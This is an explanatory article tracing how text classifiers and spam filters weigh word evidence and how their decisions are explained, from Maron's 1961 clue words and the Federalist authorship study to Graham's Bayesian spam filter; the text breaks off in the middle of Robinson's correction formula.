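# Word-level and feature-level explanations of text classifiers, from early spam filters to modern methods

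## How a text classifier scores words, and what counts as an explanation

A text classifier is a program that assigns each document to one of a fixed set of classes. Spam filters sort email into spam and legitimate mail. Other classifiers separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones, identify the language of a message, or assign a subject heading to a research paper. Most learn the task from training data, a collection of documents that people have labelled. An explanation of a classifier's decision names the evidence behind it, usually as a list of words with a number beside each. Explanations include the word lists of early spam filters, features that researchers find inside large language models, and reasons that those models write in prose.

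### From an email to a label

A text classifier given the invented email "Hi Anna, free tickets! Claim your free tickets before the meeting." first splits it into tokens, the units it works with. Here that gives eleven words and three punctuation marks, or fourteen tokens, but other splits are possible. In *Words and Tokens*, a draft chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) count 16 words in a sentence about a picnic, or 18 if punctuation counts, and say that how to treat capitals depends on the task. A spam filter has good reason to keep both punctuation and capitals, since either can be a clue. Modern language models split text into pieces of words, because new words keep appearing and no fixed list of whole words covers them all. The choice of tokens limits every later explanation. If a model splits "tickets" into "ticket" and "s", a method that scores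 tokens gives that one word two scores.

Next the program turns the tokens into features, the quantities it uses as evidence. The simplest feature is the number of times a word occurs. In Anna's email, "free" occurs twice and "meeting" once. A feature can also be the length of the message, the sender's address, or the number of words that appear on a prepared list.

The classifier then computes a score. In logistic regression, the method that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, use to introduce the subject, training gives every feature a weight. A positive weight counts towards the class and a negative weight counts against it. The program multiplies each feature's value by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias:

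score = bias + (weight₁ × value₁) + (weight₂ × value₂) + …

Each product is that feature's contribution to the score for this document. With invented weights, Anna's email comes out as follows.

| Feature | Count | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | 2 | +0.90 | +1.80 |
| claim | 1 | +1.10 | +1.10 |
| tickets | 2 | +0.45 | +0.90 |
| ! | 1 | +0.58 | +0.58 |
| meeting | 1 | −1.30 | −1.30 |
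| the seven other tokens | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| bias | | | −1.00 |
| **Score** | | | **+2.08** |

The score is in log-odds. If p is the probability that the email is spam, the odds are p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The program converts the score back to a probability with the sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). A score of 0 means even odds and a probability of 0.50. Anna's score of 2.08 means odds of about 8 to 1 and a probability of 0.89. An empty message would score only the bias, −1.00, which gives a probability of 0.27.

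Contributions add up in log-odds but not in probability. Adding 2.08 to a score of 0 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.89, but adding another 2.08 raises it only to 0.98. A statement such as "the word *free* added 20 per cent" therefore cannot be interpreted without knowing what else was in the message.

The last step is to label the email by comparing its probability of being spam with a cut-off. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, equivalent to a score of 0, the email is labelled spam. An operator who worries more about losing real mail might set the cut-off at 0.9, and then the same email, with the same contributions, would reach Anna's inbox. Because the prediction and the decision are separate, an explanation of one may not explain the other.

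### Word order and context

The filter above discards word order, an approach called the bag-of-words representation. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) illustrate it in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* with a film review in which the program counts "it" six times, "I" five times and "love" once, and ignores where the words appear. A classifier is additive if it sums separate contributions, as this filter does. Naive Bayes, an older method that derives its weights from word frequencies, also scores text with a sum of this form.

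A bag-of-words classifier is easy to explain because each word has one weight, which applies wherever the word appears. However, the weight ignores context, so "free" adds 0.90 to the score of "Are you free on Monday?" just as it does to an offer of free tickets. Negation causes similar trouble, as in "I didn't like this movie", where "like" counts in the review's favour. Jurafsky and Martin describe a simple fix in which the program attaches a NOT marker to every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "like" after "didn't" becomes a separate feature with its own weight. The classifier stays additive, but a person has to design the feature.

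A neural network learns its features instead. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then recomputes the lists through a series of layers. In the networks behind modern language models, the numbers for one token depend on the tokens around it, so "free" before "tickets" and "free" before "on Monday" get different values. The final step is often another weighted sum, much like the one in the table, but it runs over learned quantities that have no names, so the network has no single weight for "free". Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024) write in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, that each node of a decision tree is a rule a person can read, while it is far from obvious what a node or a layer of a neural network represents.

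### Why was this email spam?

Anna could mean several things by asking why the filter caught her email.

She may want to know which words added to the score. The table shows that "free" added the most, followed by "claim", "tickets" and the exclamation mark, while "meeting" lowered the score.

She may instead want to know which words would change the label if she removed them. Removing "free", the largest contributor in the table, lowers the score to 0.28 and the probability to 0.57, so the email is still spam. Removing any other single word doesn't change the label either. The label does change if she removes "free" and any one of "claim", "tickets" or the exclamation mark, or if she removes those three and keeps "free". Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, define an explanation as a set of inputs like these, whose removal changes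 the decision and which contains no smaller set that would do the same.

They also constructed a case in which the two answers differ. A system has three features, A₁, A₂ and A₃, all present with the value 1. Its score is A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, which equals 22, and it acts whenever the score is at least 1. They measured importance with Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the score over every order in which the features could be added. A₃ adds 20 if it comes last, 10 if it comes second and nothing if it comes first, for an average of 10. A₁ and A₂ get 6 each, so A₃ is the most important feature for the score. But without A₃ the score is still 2, which is above the threshold, and A₃ alone gives a score of 0. The decision changes only if both A₁ and A₂ are removed.

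Fernández-Loría and colleagues also calculated weights that measure each feature's effect on the decision instead of the score. The weights became 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which correctly drops A₃. But a second system, whose score is A₁ × A₂, gets the same weights. Removing either feature alone is enough to change the second system's decision, but not the first's. A ranked list of words can describe the score correctly and still leave Anna unable to tell what would have got her email through.

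Finally, she may want to know which words the filter relies on in general. Her email can't show this, because the filter's heaviest weight may be on a word she never used, such as "pharmacy". General reliance depends on both a feature's weight and how common it is. A heavy weight on a word that appears in one message out of a million rarely affects the filter's decisions.

These questions are all about the program. As Fernández-Loría and colleagues point out, changing the inputs and watching the output shows what caused the system's decision, but need not reveal anything about causes outside the system. For example, it can show that the word "free" pushed the score of Anna's email over the filter's threshold without showing whether free offers are a sign of fraud.

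### One decision or the whole model

Researchers call an explanation of a single decision local and an explanation of a model's overall behaviour global. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that work on language tends to favour local explanations, because individual predictions are easier to inspect and check. Some applications call for both. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) defines explainable text classification as producing both kinds, with a written reason for each document and a set of plain-language rules for the model.

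Even in an additive classifier, a feature's weight and its contribution to a particular score can look quite different. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of a short film review scored on six features. These include the number of positive words, with a weight of 2.5, the number of negative words, with a weight of −5.0, and the natural logarithm of the review's length, with a weight of 0.7. Length has a small enough weight that someone reading only the list of weights would overlook it. The review has 66 words and punctuation marks, so the logarithm is 4.19 and length contributes 2.93 to the score. The final score is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 that the review is positive. Without the length term, the score would be −2.10 and the label would be negative.

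The length feature also makes it unclear what "without" means. The figure of 2.93 compares this review with a review one token long, where the logarithm of length is 0. Compared with another review of 66 tokens, length contributes nothing. The input used for comparison is called the baseline. For a word count, the natural baseline is zero, meaning the word is absent, and people seldom notice that they have chosen a baseline.

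An additive classifier is explainable by construction, in the sense that its table of contributions is the calculation itself. A neural network has no such table, so somebody has to construct one after training. This is called post-hoc explanation, and an attribution method is a procedure that splits a network's prediction into one contribution per word or feature. Sarpong and Commey (2026) reviewed the main families of these methods in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* and concluded that all of them rely on assumptions. Each method depends on choices such as the baseline, what it means for a feature to be absent, or which altered versions of the text count as similar to the original. Two methods can therefore give different scores for the same word in the same email even if both do the arithmetic correctly.

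A built-in explanation is not always the safer kind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs checking like any other. Their example is attention, a component of many neural networks that produces a weight for each token. Some researchers treated those weights as a ready-made explanation, but later work cast doubt on this. A plain weighted sum is easy to check because anyone can redo the addition.

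### Faithfulness and plausibility

The check tests for faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what the classifier actually used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right and whether or not the explanation is faithful. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples of how the two can differ. A printout of every weight in a network would be perfectly faithful, but nobody could make sense of it. Asking people which words they would go by, then presenting their answers as the model's reasons, would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that had nothing to do with the model.

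An invented case shows how the second extreme might arise. A company trains a neural spam filter on a collection in which all the spam happened to pass through one mail server, whose name appears in each message's header. The filter learns to rely on the server's name, which is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the intended task. Anna's email comes through the same server, and the filter gives it a spam probability of 0.97. A separate program, which the company built to imitate explanations written by people, displays three words: "free", "claim", "tickets". Anna finds this explanation entirely convincing. Yet if she deletes all three words, the probability is still 0.96, and if the original message goes through another server, the probability drops to 0.08. She could not have told from the list that the filter would also block a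 colleague's lunch invitation sent through the same server.

A list that looks wrong is no easier to interpret, because the list alone cannot show whether the problem is in the classifier or in the explanation. Suppose the explanation of a film-review classifier consists of "the" and "a". Lyu and colleagues note that the classifier may really depend on those words, through some accident of its training data, or it may depend on "awesome" and "great" while the explanation fails to reflect that.

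Correct labels do not show how a classifier chose them. *Evaluation and Interpretability, Pt. II* (Mueller, 2026), a set of lecture slides, presents a sentiment classifier that labels "The movie was great" positive and "I hated it" negative. The classifier checks for six keywords and answers "positive" whenever none of them occurs, so it would label "It was dreadful" positive.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people's opinions of an explanation cannot measure its faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Nor can an explanation's usefulness measure its faithfulness. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, although the highlights never reflect how the model reached an answer. A convincing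 but unfaithful explanation can also cause harm, for example when a judge relies on one to understand a program that predicts reoffending.

Faithfulness is a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out, so Jacovi and Goldberg ask for measures of how faithful an explanation is and whether that is enough for a given model, task or type of input. Researchers have since devised many such measures, most of them indirect, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes validating them as an open problem.

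## Clue words and additive evidence, 1961 to 1998

### Ninety clue words

*Automatic indexing* (Maron, 1961) describes an early attempt to classify documents by their words. Maron wanted a program to assign each abstract about computing to one of 32 subject categories. He sorted 260 abstracts into the categories, then removed articles, prepositions and other common words, words that occurred fewer than three times, and words such as "data" and "computer" that appear throughout the field. About 1,000 words remained. He counted how often each one appeared in each category, went through the lists by hand, and kept 90 "clue words" whose counts peaked in a particular category. The program looked for these clue words in a new abstract and used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, to predict its category.

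Maron tried the program on 145 new abstracts. Twenty contained no clue words and 40 had only one. For the remaining 85, the program chose the right category 44 times, or 51.8 per cent. A random guess among the 32 categories would be right about 3 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose with the number of clue words, from 48.7 per cent for abstracts with one to 100 per cent for those with six or more.

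The program scored 84.6 per cent on the abstracts that had supplied the clue words. Part of the gap came from the way Maron chose the words. In 1963 Harold Borko and Myrna Bernick applied his formula to the same abstracts with a new set of 21 categories. With Maron's words, the formula classified 79.6 per cent of the old abstracts correctly but only 45.5 per cent of the new ones. With 90 words chosen by frequency, the figures were 62.7 and 58.0 per cent. Some of Maron's clue words therefore reflected chance features of the 260 abstracts he had started from, and nobody could have identified those words by reading the list.

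### Weight of evidence

Clue words differ in how much they reveal, so a program that combines them needs a measure of what each one is worth. Alan Turing had devised one for wartime codebreaking in 1940 or 1941, according to his main statistical assistant, I. J. Good (1979), in *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II*. Turing compared how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true with how probable it would be if the hypothesis were false. The ratio of the two is the Bayes factor, and multiplying the initial odds by it gives the final odds. Its logarithm is the weight of evidence, a name that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had used in 1878. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so, as Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, puts it:

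initial log-odds + weight of evidence = final log-odds

Suppose a die is either fair or loaded so that it shows a six one third of the time. A six is twice as likely with the loaded die, so each six adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the log-odds that the die is loaded. Any other result has a probability of 2/3 with the loaded die and 5/6 with the fair one. The ratio is 4/5, so each such roll subtracts 0.22. After three sixes in ten rolls, the total is +0.52, which moves even odds to about 1.7 to 1.

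Turing measured evidence in decibans. A deciban is a tenth of a base-10 logarithm, or about 0.23 on the natural scale, and is named after Banbury, where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. Good thought the smallest change in evidence a person can sense was about a deciban or half a deciban. By that standard, a person would hardly notice the evidence from a word that adds 0.1 to a spam score, so there is little reason to include the word in an explanation.

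The weights of die rolls add up because the rolls are independent. In general, the weight of a second item of evidence must be calculated as if the first were already known. Good notes that the items can be weighed separately and summed only when they are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. Words in a document seldom meet that condition.

### Who wrote the disputed *Federalist* papers?

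The first large demonstration of word-by-word evidence was a study of the disputed *Federalist* papers. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published the 77 papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the U.S. Constitution. Historians agreed on who wrote most of them, but Hamilton and Madison both had claims to the same twelve. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) tried to settle the question by counting words. The two men's styles were hard to distinguish, and an earlier count had put their average sentence lengths at 34.55 and 34.59 words.

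A word such as "war" was risky evidence, because its rate depends on whether an essay is about armies or elections. Mosteller and Wallace called such words contextual and preferred the small grammatical words that writers use on any subject. The best was "upon", which Hamilton used about 3 times per thousand words and Madison about once per six thousand.

Turning those rates into evidence takes a model of how word counts vary. The simplest is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. If a word occurs x times in a paper of w thousand words, and the authors' rates per thousand are H and M, its contribution to the log-odds for Hamilton is

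x × ln(H / M) − w × (H − M)

For "upon", H / M is 18, so each occurrence adds 2.89. The second part of the formula subtracts 5.67 in a paper of 2,000 words, however many times the word occurs. These rounded rates give the following contributions.

| Occurrences of "upon" in 2,000 words | Contribution to log-odds for Hamilton | Odds from this word alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.67 | 290 to 1 for Madison |
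| 1 | −2.78 | 16 to 1 for Madison |
| 2 | +0.11 | about even |
| 3 | +3.00 | 20 to 1 for Hamilton |

The strongest evidence for Madison in the table is the absence of a word from the text. An explanation that only highlights words in the text would miss it.

Mosteller and Wallace made this calculation more cautious in two ways. First, they distrusted the raw rates, since they had picked many of the words because Hamilton's and Madison's rates looked different. "Also" occurred 26 times in 94,000 words of Hamilton and 80 times in 114,000 words of Madison, or 0.28 and 0.70 per thousand. Their preferred correction, roughly equivalent to adding ten occurrences to each count, moved the estimates closer together, to 0.31 and 0.67. Second, they replaced the Poisson distribution with the negative binomial, which allows an author's rate to vary from one paper to another. This made a large difference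 when a rare word appeared unusually often. In one of Madison's own papers, for example, it shrank the contribution of "according" from −9.52 to −2.48.

The final analysis used 30 words. In one typical version, the log-odds pointed to the right author for all 98 papers of known authorship and to Madison for all twelve disputed ones. Totals for the disputed papers ranged from −5.8 for No. 55 to −21.9 for No. 51. With the Poisson model, the same two papers scored −7.1 and −33.4. Both versions used the same words and counts, so a reader who saw only one list of contributions could not tell how much the numbers depended on the choice of distribution.

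Mosteller and Wallace also encountered Maron's problem in a separate, simpler analysis with 20 words. They chose and weighted the words on half the known papers, then tested them on the other half. The gap between the two authors' average scores fell from 6.9 standard deviations on the first half to 4.5 on the second. "Upon" remained useful, but the words they had suspected were most contextual were nearly useless on the second half.

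They also discovered, too late to redo the calculations, that the texts had changed between the newspapers and the book edition they had mostly used. An editor had dropped an "upon" from No. 58, and restoring it moved the total from −18.0 to −15.2. "Whilst", one of Madison's characteristic words, appeared twice in No. 51, but Hamilton had added one of the two while preparing the book, and the program had counted it as evidence that Madison wrote the paper.

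Mosteller and Wallace concluded that Madison very likely wrote all twelve papers, though after deflating the odds they rated No. 55 at only 80 to 1. They were cautious about the larger odds because their model assumed that either Madison or Hamilton had written each paper independently, and it left out possibilities such as Madison heavily revising Hamilton's drafts or a mistake in the calculations. Even a small chance of either makes odds of millions to one hard to believe.

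### Deriving naive Bayes

Naive Bayes applies the same reasoning to any two classes of document. For a spam filter, let D be the words of a message. Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the message is spam:

P(spam | D) = P(D | spam) × P(spam) / P(D)

The vertical bar means "given". The same formula holds for legitimate mail, and dividing one by the other cancels P(D):

odds of spam = [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] × [P(D | spam) / P(D | legitimate)]

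The first ratio is the prior odds, the odds before anyone reads the message. The second is the Bayes factor for the whole text, and nobody can estimate it directly, because hardly any message arrives twice in exactly the same words. The naive step is to assume that, within each class, words occur independently of one another. The probability of the text is then the product of the probabilities of its words, and the Bayes factor becomes a product of one ratio per word. Taking logarithms gives

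log-odds of spam = ln[P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + ln[P(word₁ | spam) / P(word₁ | legitimate)] + ln[P(word₂ | spam) / P(word₂ | legitimate)] + …

This is the prior plus each word's weight of evidence. A fuller version also adds a term for every word on the filter's list that is missing from the message, just as the absence of "upon" counted towards Madison. The example here omits those terms and assumes even prior odds, so the prior contributes 0.

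Imagine a filter trained on 100 spam and 100 legitimate messages. A new message contains "free", "prize" and "meeting".

| Word | Spam messages containing it | Legitimate messages containing it | Ratio | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 40 | 10 | 4 | +1.39 |
| prize | 20 | 1 | 20 | +3.00 |
| meeting | 2 | 20 | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| **Total** | | | **8** | **+2.08** |

The total is the logarithm of 4 × 20 × 0.1, or 8. It differs by 0.01 from the sum of the contributions because they are rounded. The odds of spam are 8 to 1, so the probability of spam is 8/9, or about 0.89.

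"Prize" contributes the most but has the least data behind it, since its ratio of 20 depends on a single legitimate message. If one more legitimate message in the training data had mentioned a prize, the ratio would be 10 and the odds for the new message would drop to 4 to 1. If no legitimate message had mentioned one, the ratio would be infinite. Small corrections to the counts, like the one for "also", limit such ratios.

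### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that the new message also contains "offer", and that in the training data "offer" appears in exactly the messages that contain "free". Its counts are therefore also 40 and 10, and the filter gives it a contribution of +1.39. The total rises to 3.47, the odds to 32 to 1 and the probability to 0.97. But "offer" adds no evidence once "free" has been counted. In messages that contain "free", the probability of "offer" is 1 in both classes, so its weight of evidence is ln(1/1) = 0 and the odds should have stayed at 8 to 1.

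The table of contributions is still perfectly faithful to the classifier's score. If the sender deletes "offer", the filter's odds fall from 32:1 to 8:1, as the table implies. But the table is misleading about the evidence, because it presents one clue as two. There is also no single correct way to divide the credit between the two words, which together are worth 1.39. Whichever word is counted first gets all of it, and the other gets nothing. Logistic regression fits all its weights together, so it can avoid the double counting by splitting the 1.39 between the words, but the data do not determine the split.

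The size of the error depends on the words. In this example the log-odds would have to shrink by 40 per cent to be right. For the *Federalist* papers, Mosteller and Wallace estimated that the log-odds should be reduced by about 9 per cent to correct for treating the words as independent, though they pointed out that the assumption can also make the odds too small. The risk is greater with advertisements, because their stock phrases repeatedly bring the same words together.

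### A junk-mail filter in 1998

By the late 1990s, commercial programs let people write their own rules for blocking junk mail. *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail* (1998), by Sahami, Dumais and colleagues, argued that such rules needed constant maintenance and gave only a yes or a no, with no degree of confidence. They trained a naive Bayes filter instead. Besides single words, it could use about 35 hand-picked phrases, including "FREE!", "only $" and "be over 21". They added about 20 other features, most of them from a short brainstorming meeting. These included the sender's type of address (junk almost never came from universities), whether the message had attachments, whether it arrived at night, and the percentage of characters in the subject line that were neither letters nor digits. This last feature let the filter count a subject line like "$$$$ BIG MONEY $$$$" as evidence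 even if the words had not appeared in its training data.

A program then dropped words that appeared fewer than three times and ranked the remaining features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a feature is present reduces uncertainty about the class. To score each feature, the program summed P(x, c) × ln[P(x, c) / (P(x) × P(c))] over every combination of feature value x and class c. The filter used the 500 highest-scoring features.

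Mutual information reflects both how common a word is and how strongly it points to one class. In the three-word example, "free" scores 0.063 and "prize" 0.058, although "prize" contributes more than twice as much evidence when it appears in a message. Sahami and colleagues expected that using fewer features would also reduce the harm from the independence assumption. But the ranking cannot remove duplicates, because it scores each feature alone. "Free" and "offer" would get identical scores, and the filter could include both.

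To avoid losing real mail, Sahami and colleagues set the filter's cut-off at a probability of 99.9 per cent, or odds of 999 to 1. They doubted that naive Bayes gave accurate probabilities but, after looking at the values, judged the cut-off reasonable. Double counting can push a message past even this strict cut-off. The earlier message had odds of 8 to 1, and four words that behaved like "offer" would raise them to 2,048 to 1 without adding any new evidence.

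They trained the filter on 1,538 messages and tested it on 251 that arrived later. Junk precision is the share of messages labelled junk that were junk, and junk recall is the share of all junk that the filter caught. The measures for legitimate mail work the same way.

| Features available | Junk precision | Junk recall | Legitimate precision | Legitimate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.1% | 94.3% | 87.7% | 93.4% |
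| Words and phrases | 97.6% | 94.3% | 87.8% | 94.7% |
| Words, phrases and other features | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.2% | 100.0% |

The phrases made little difference, but the other features helped a lot. Judging by the percentages, they cut the number of legitimate messages lost from four to none, out of 76. A list of suspicious words would have explained this filter poorly, because some of its most useful evidence lay outside the text.

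The test was easier than real use because the messages came from people's saved mail, which left out legitimate messages that someone had read once and deleted. Sahami and colleagues therefore ran a second test on everything one person received in a week, after training the filter on 2,593 of that person's messages from the previous year. It caught 36 of 45 junk messages and wrongly flagged 3 of 177 legitimate ones. Two of the three were news stories about "hype" in the search-engine business. The third began "Check out this spam..." and included the full text of a forwarded advertisement.

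## Spam filters that listed their evidence, from 2002

By 2002, some spam filters showed users the evidence for their decisions. SpamAssassin, an open-source filter, checks each message against a long list of rules, each worth a number of points. If the total reaches a threshold, normally 5, it marks the message as spam and reports which rules matched. In a post to a mailing list for users of the Squid web cache, Smith (2003) examined one of these reports, which an old copy of SpamAssassin had attached to a message on the list.

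| Rule | What it found | Points |
|---|---|---|
| TO_ADDRESS_EQ_REAL | The recipient's address also appears as the recipient's name | +2.1 |
| DATE_IN_FUTURE_06_12 | The message is dated 6 to 12 hours after it arrived | +1.7 |
| USER_AGENT_MOZILLA_XM | The sender used Netscape, a "non-spam" mail program | +1.0 |
| SPAM_PHRASE_00_01 | The message has a low score for spam phrases | +0.6 |
| X_ACCEPT_LANG | The message has a header naming the sender's language | −0.4 |
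| **Total** | | **5.0** |

Smith noticed that the Netscape rule had the wrong sign. The rule describes a mark of legitimate mail, so it should have subtracted points, and Smith blamed a bug in the old version. Anyone could find the error by reading the list and adding up the points. Even if the rule had added no points, the message would have scored 4.0 and passed.

Other odd signs came from the way scores were set, not from bugs. A SpamAssassin user asked a Debian mailing list why a piece of spam had lost 0.2 points from its spam score for telling the reader how to stop further messages, and 0.3 for another typical excuse. *Re: SpamAssassin weightings* (2003) explained that a genetic algorithm had set the scores. It started with random scores, altered them at random, and kept the versions that best sorted a collection of known mail. In that collection, a negative score for an excuse could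 keep some legitimate messages from being marked as spam without letting more spam through.

The developers later switched to a perceptron, which has the same form as logistic regression. According to Apache SpamAssassin's wiki, it is a single unit whose weights they convert into points. Some rules, such as BAYES_80 and BAYES_99, report the result of a separate component that classifies a message by its words. According to Apache SpamAssassin's *How are the scores assigned*, BAYES_80 may get more points than BAYES_99, even though BAYES_99 means that the words look more like spam. Messages with the most suspicious words usually match many other rules too, so the program can lower the points for BAYES_99 and still catch them. A rule's points therefore depend on which other rules tend to match the same messages, so they are a poor guide to how strong the rule's evidence is by itself.

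### Graham's fifteen words

In *A Plan for Spam*, Graham (2002) objected that neither users nor developers knew what a rule-based filter's score meant. Graham, a programmer who was building a mail reader, had spent six months writing rules before trying word statistics. He wanted every clue to have a probability. In his mail, "sex" indicated a 0.97 probability of spam and "sexy" 0.99. Together they indicated 0.9997, a figure calculated from the rules of probability rather than set by a developer's judgment.

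His program started with about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 good ones. It split everything into tokens, including the headers and the HTML code that controls a message's appearance, and counted how often each token occurred in each collection. If a token occurred b times in the spam and g times in the good mail, its spam probability was

p = (b / number of spam messages) / (b / number of spam messages + 2g / number of good messages)

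with each of the two rates capped at 1. The 2 doubles the counts for good mail, a bias that Graham added by trial and error to avoid losing legitimate messages. For example, a token that occurred 40 times in the spam and 10 times in the good mail would get 0.67 instead of 0.80. In log-odds, doubling subtracts ln 2, or 0.69, from the evidence of an ordinary token found in both collections.

The program ignored tokens with a total count below five after the doubling. It limited probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, so a token found only in spam got 0.99 and one found only in good mail got 0.01. A word that had appeared in neither got 0.4, on the theory that spammers' words are "all too familiar".

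For a new message, the program picked the fifteen tokens with probabilities furthest from 0.5 and combined them:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) / [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

If P was above 0.9, the filter classified the message as spam. This is naive Bayes with even prior odds, so combining the probabilities is equivalent to adding their log-odds. Graham printed the fifteen tokens for one spam message with an unusual mixture of evidence. The last column converts his probabilities to contributions to this sum.

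| Token | Spam probability | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| madam, promotion, republic | 0.990 each | +4.60 each |
| enter | 0.908 | +2.28 |
| quality | 0.892 | +2.11 |
| investment | 0.857 | +1.79 |
| valuable | 0.823 | +1.54 |
| very | 0.148 | −1.75 |
| organization | 0.125 | −1.95 |
| supported, people's | 0.090 each | −2.31 each |
| sorry | 0.082 | −2.41 |
| standardization | 0.073 | −2.53 |
| shortest, mandatory | 0.047 each | −3.00 each |
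| **Total** | **0.9027** | **+2.23** |

The evidence for spam adds up to 21.51 and the evidence against it to 19.28, a difference of 2.23. The threshold of 0.9 is equivalent to log-odds of 2.20, so the filter caught this message by 0.03.

If the sender had left out "madam", subtracting its 4.60 from the total would give −2.37, a probability of 0.09. But the filter always uses fifteen tokens, so a sixteenth would replace "madam". That token can be no further from 0.5 than "valuable", so it would contribute between −1.54 and +1.54, and the new total would be between −3.91 and −0.83. The message would get through at any total in that range, but deleting "madam" could lower the total by anywhere from 3.06 to 6.14, and a reader can't tell the exact amount from the list.

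In Graham's more typical example, all fifteen tokens, including "intimail", "$7500", "unsecured" and "platinum", had a probability of 0.99. The message contained more tokens with the same probability, and these were just the first fifteen the program found. Each has a listed contribution of 4.60, but deleting any one of them would not change the score, because another token with the same contribution would replace it.

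### Accidental, mistaken and invisible clues

Graham examined each clue in the mixed message. "Republic" had a high score because it often appeared in emails from Nigerian fraudsters, and once or twice in spam about Korea and South Africa. This message was a different kind of spam, so the word seemed to have helped by accident. Graham thought it was not entirely a coincidence, since dubious business offers often involve countries with the word in their official names. He had found many such accidents in his data, and they usually moved the score in the right direction.

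"Enter", on the other hand, was "a genuine miss". In Graham's spam it occurred mostly in instructions for unsubscribing, but here the sender had used it innocently. Graham said that the method could tolerate quite a lot of misses, and his overall results support him, since the filter missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and had not yet blocked a legitimate one. For this message, though, the filter gave the right answer only because of the clue that Graham considered a miss. Without "enter" the total would be −0.06, and even the strongest possible sixteenth token would raise it only to 1.49, a probability of 0.82.

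Another of Graham's best clues was "ff0000", the HTML code for bright red, which was as good a sign of spam as any pornographic term. The recipient would see red letters but not the code. Graham had never thought of looking for it, and he was just as surprised that "describe" appeared in none of his 4,000 spam messages. Explanations that list only sensible-looking words would leave out some of the filter's most accurate evidence.

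### How much is "free" worth?

In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham (2003) made the filter's tokens more specific. The new version distinguished capitals from lowercase letters, kept exclamation marks, and marked tokens that occurred in web addresses or in the subject, sender, recipient or return-address line. The old filter had given every form of "free" the same spam probability of 0.7602, or log-odds of +1.15, whereas the new one scored the forms separately.

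| Form and position | Spam probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| FREE in the subject line | 0.9999 | +9.21 |
| free!! | 0.9999 | +9.21 |
| free in the recipient line | 0.9998 | +8.52 |
| free in the subject line | 0.9782 | +3.80 |
| free! | 0.9199 | +2.44 |
| Free | 0.9198 | +2.44 |
| free in a web address | 0.9091 | +2.30 |
| FREE | 0.8747 | +1.94 |
| free in the sender line | 0.7636 | +1.17 |
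| free | 0.6546 | +0.64 |

An explanation that listed only the word "free" could refer to evidence anywhere from very weak to nearly conclusive. To be accurate, the list has to name the feature, here a word in a particular form and place.

More precise features increased the filter's vocabulary from about 23,000 tokens to 187,000, and many forms were too rare in the data to have a probability. If the filter had no probability for "free!" in the subject line, it looked up simpler forms, such as "free!" in the body or plain "free", and used the probability furthest from 0.5. The probability listed beside a token could therefore come from a different token.

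The new tokens also caused one of the filter's first serious mistakes. It blocked a legitimate email from someone in Egypt who had written entirely in capitals, because the many capitalised words made it resemble a Nigerian fraud email. Graham called this a bug, since the filter counted capitals separately for every word when writing in capitals is one feature of the whole message. The old filter, which ignored capitalisation, would have let the email through.

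### Was the result a probability?

Graham's independence assumption also undermined his case against scores, because it made the final number far too extreme. Tim Peters, a leading developer of SpamBayes, an open-source filter based on Graham's idea, warned Python's developers in a message that Graham had "pulled his formulas out of thin air" and that part of the scoring was dubious (Peters, 2002). He later posted an experiment to a discussion that also included Robinson and Louis (2002). 5,000 times, he generated 50 random probabilities, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and combined them with Graham's formula. The inputs contained no evidence either way, yet 4,132 of the results, or 83 per cent, were below 0.05 or above 0.95.

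In early versions of SpamBayes, a long message might contain hundreds of tokens with a spam probability of 0.01 and hundreds more at 0.99, so the result depended on which of them the program happened to pick. The developers called this "cancellation disease".

Part of the cure was a better treatment of rare words. With Graham's limits, a token seen in a handful of spam messages got the same 0.99 as one seen in a thousand. Robinson, in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*, proposed to mix the observed figure with a prior assumption. If p is the observed spam probability of a word and n is the number of messages that contain it, the corrected probability is

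f = (s × x + n × p) / (s + n)

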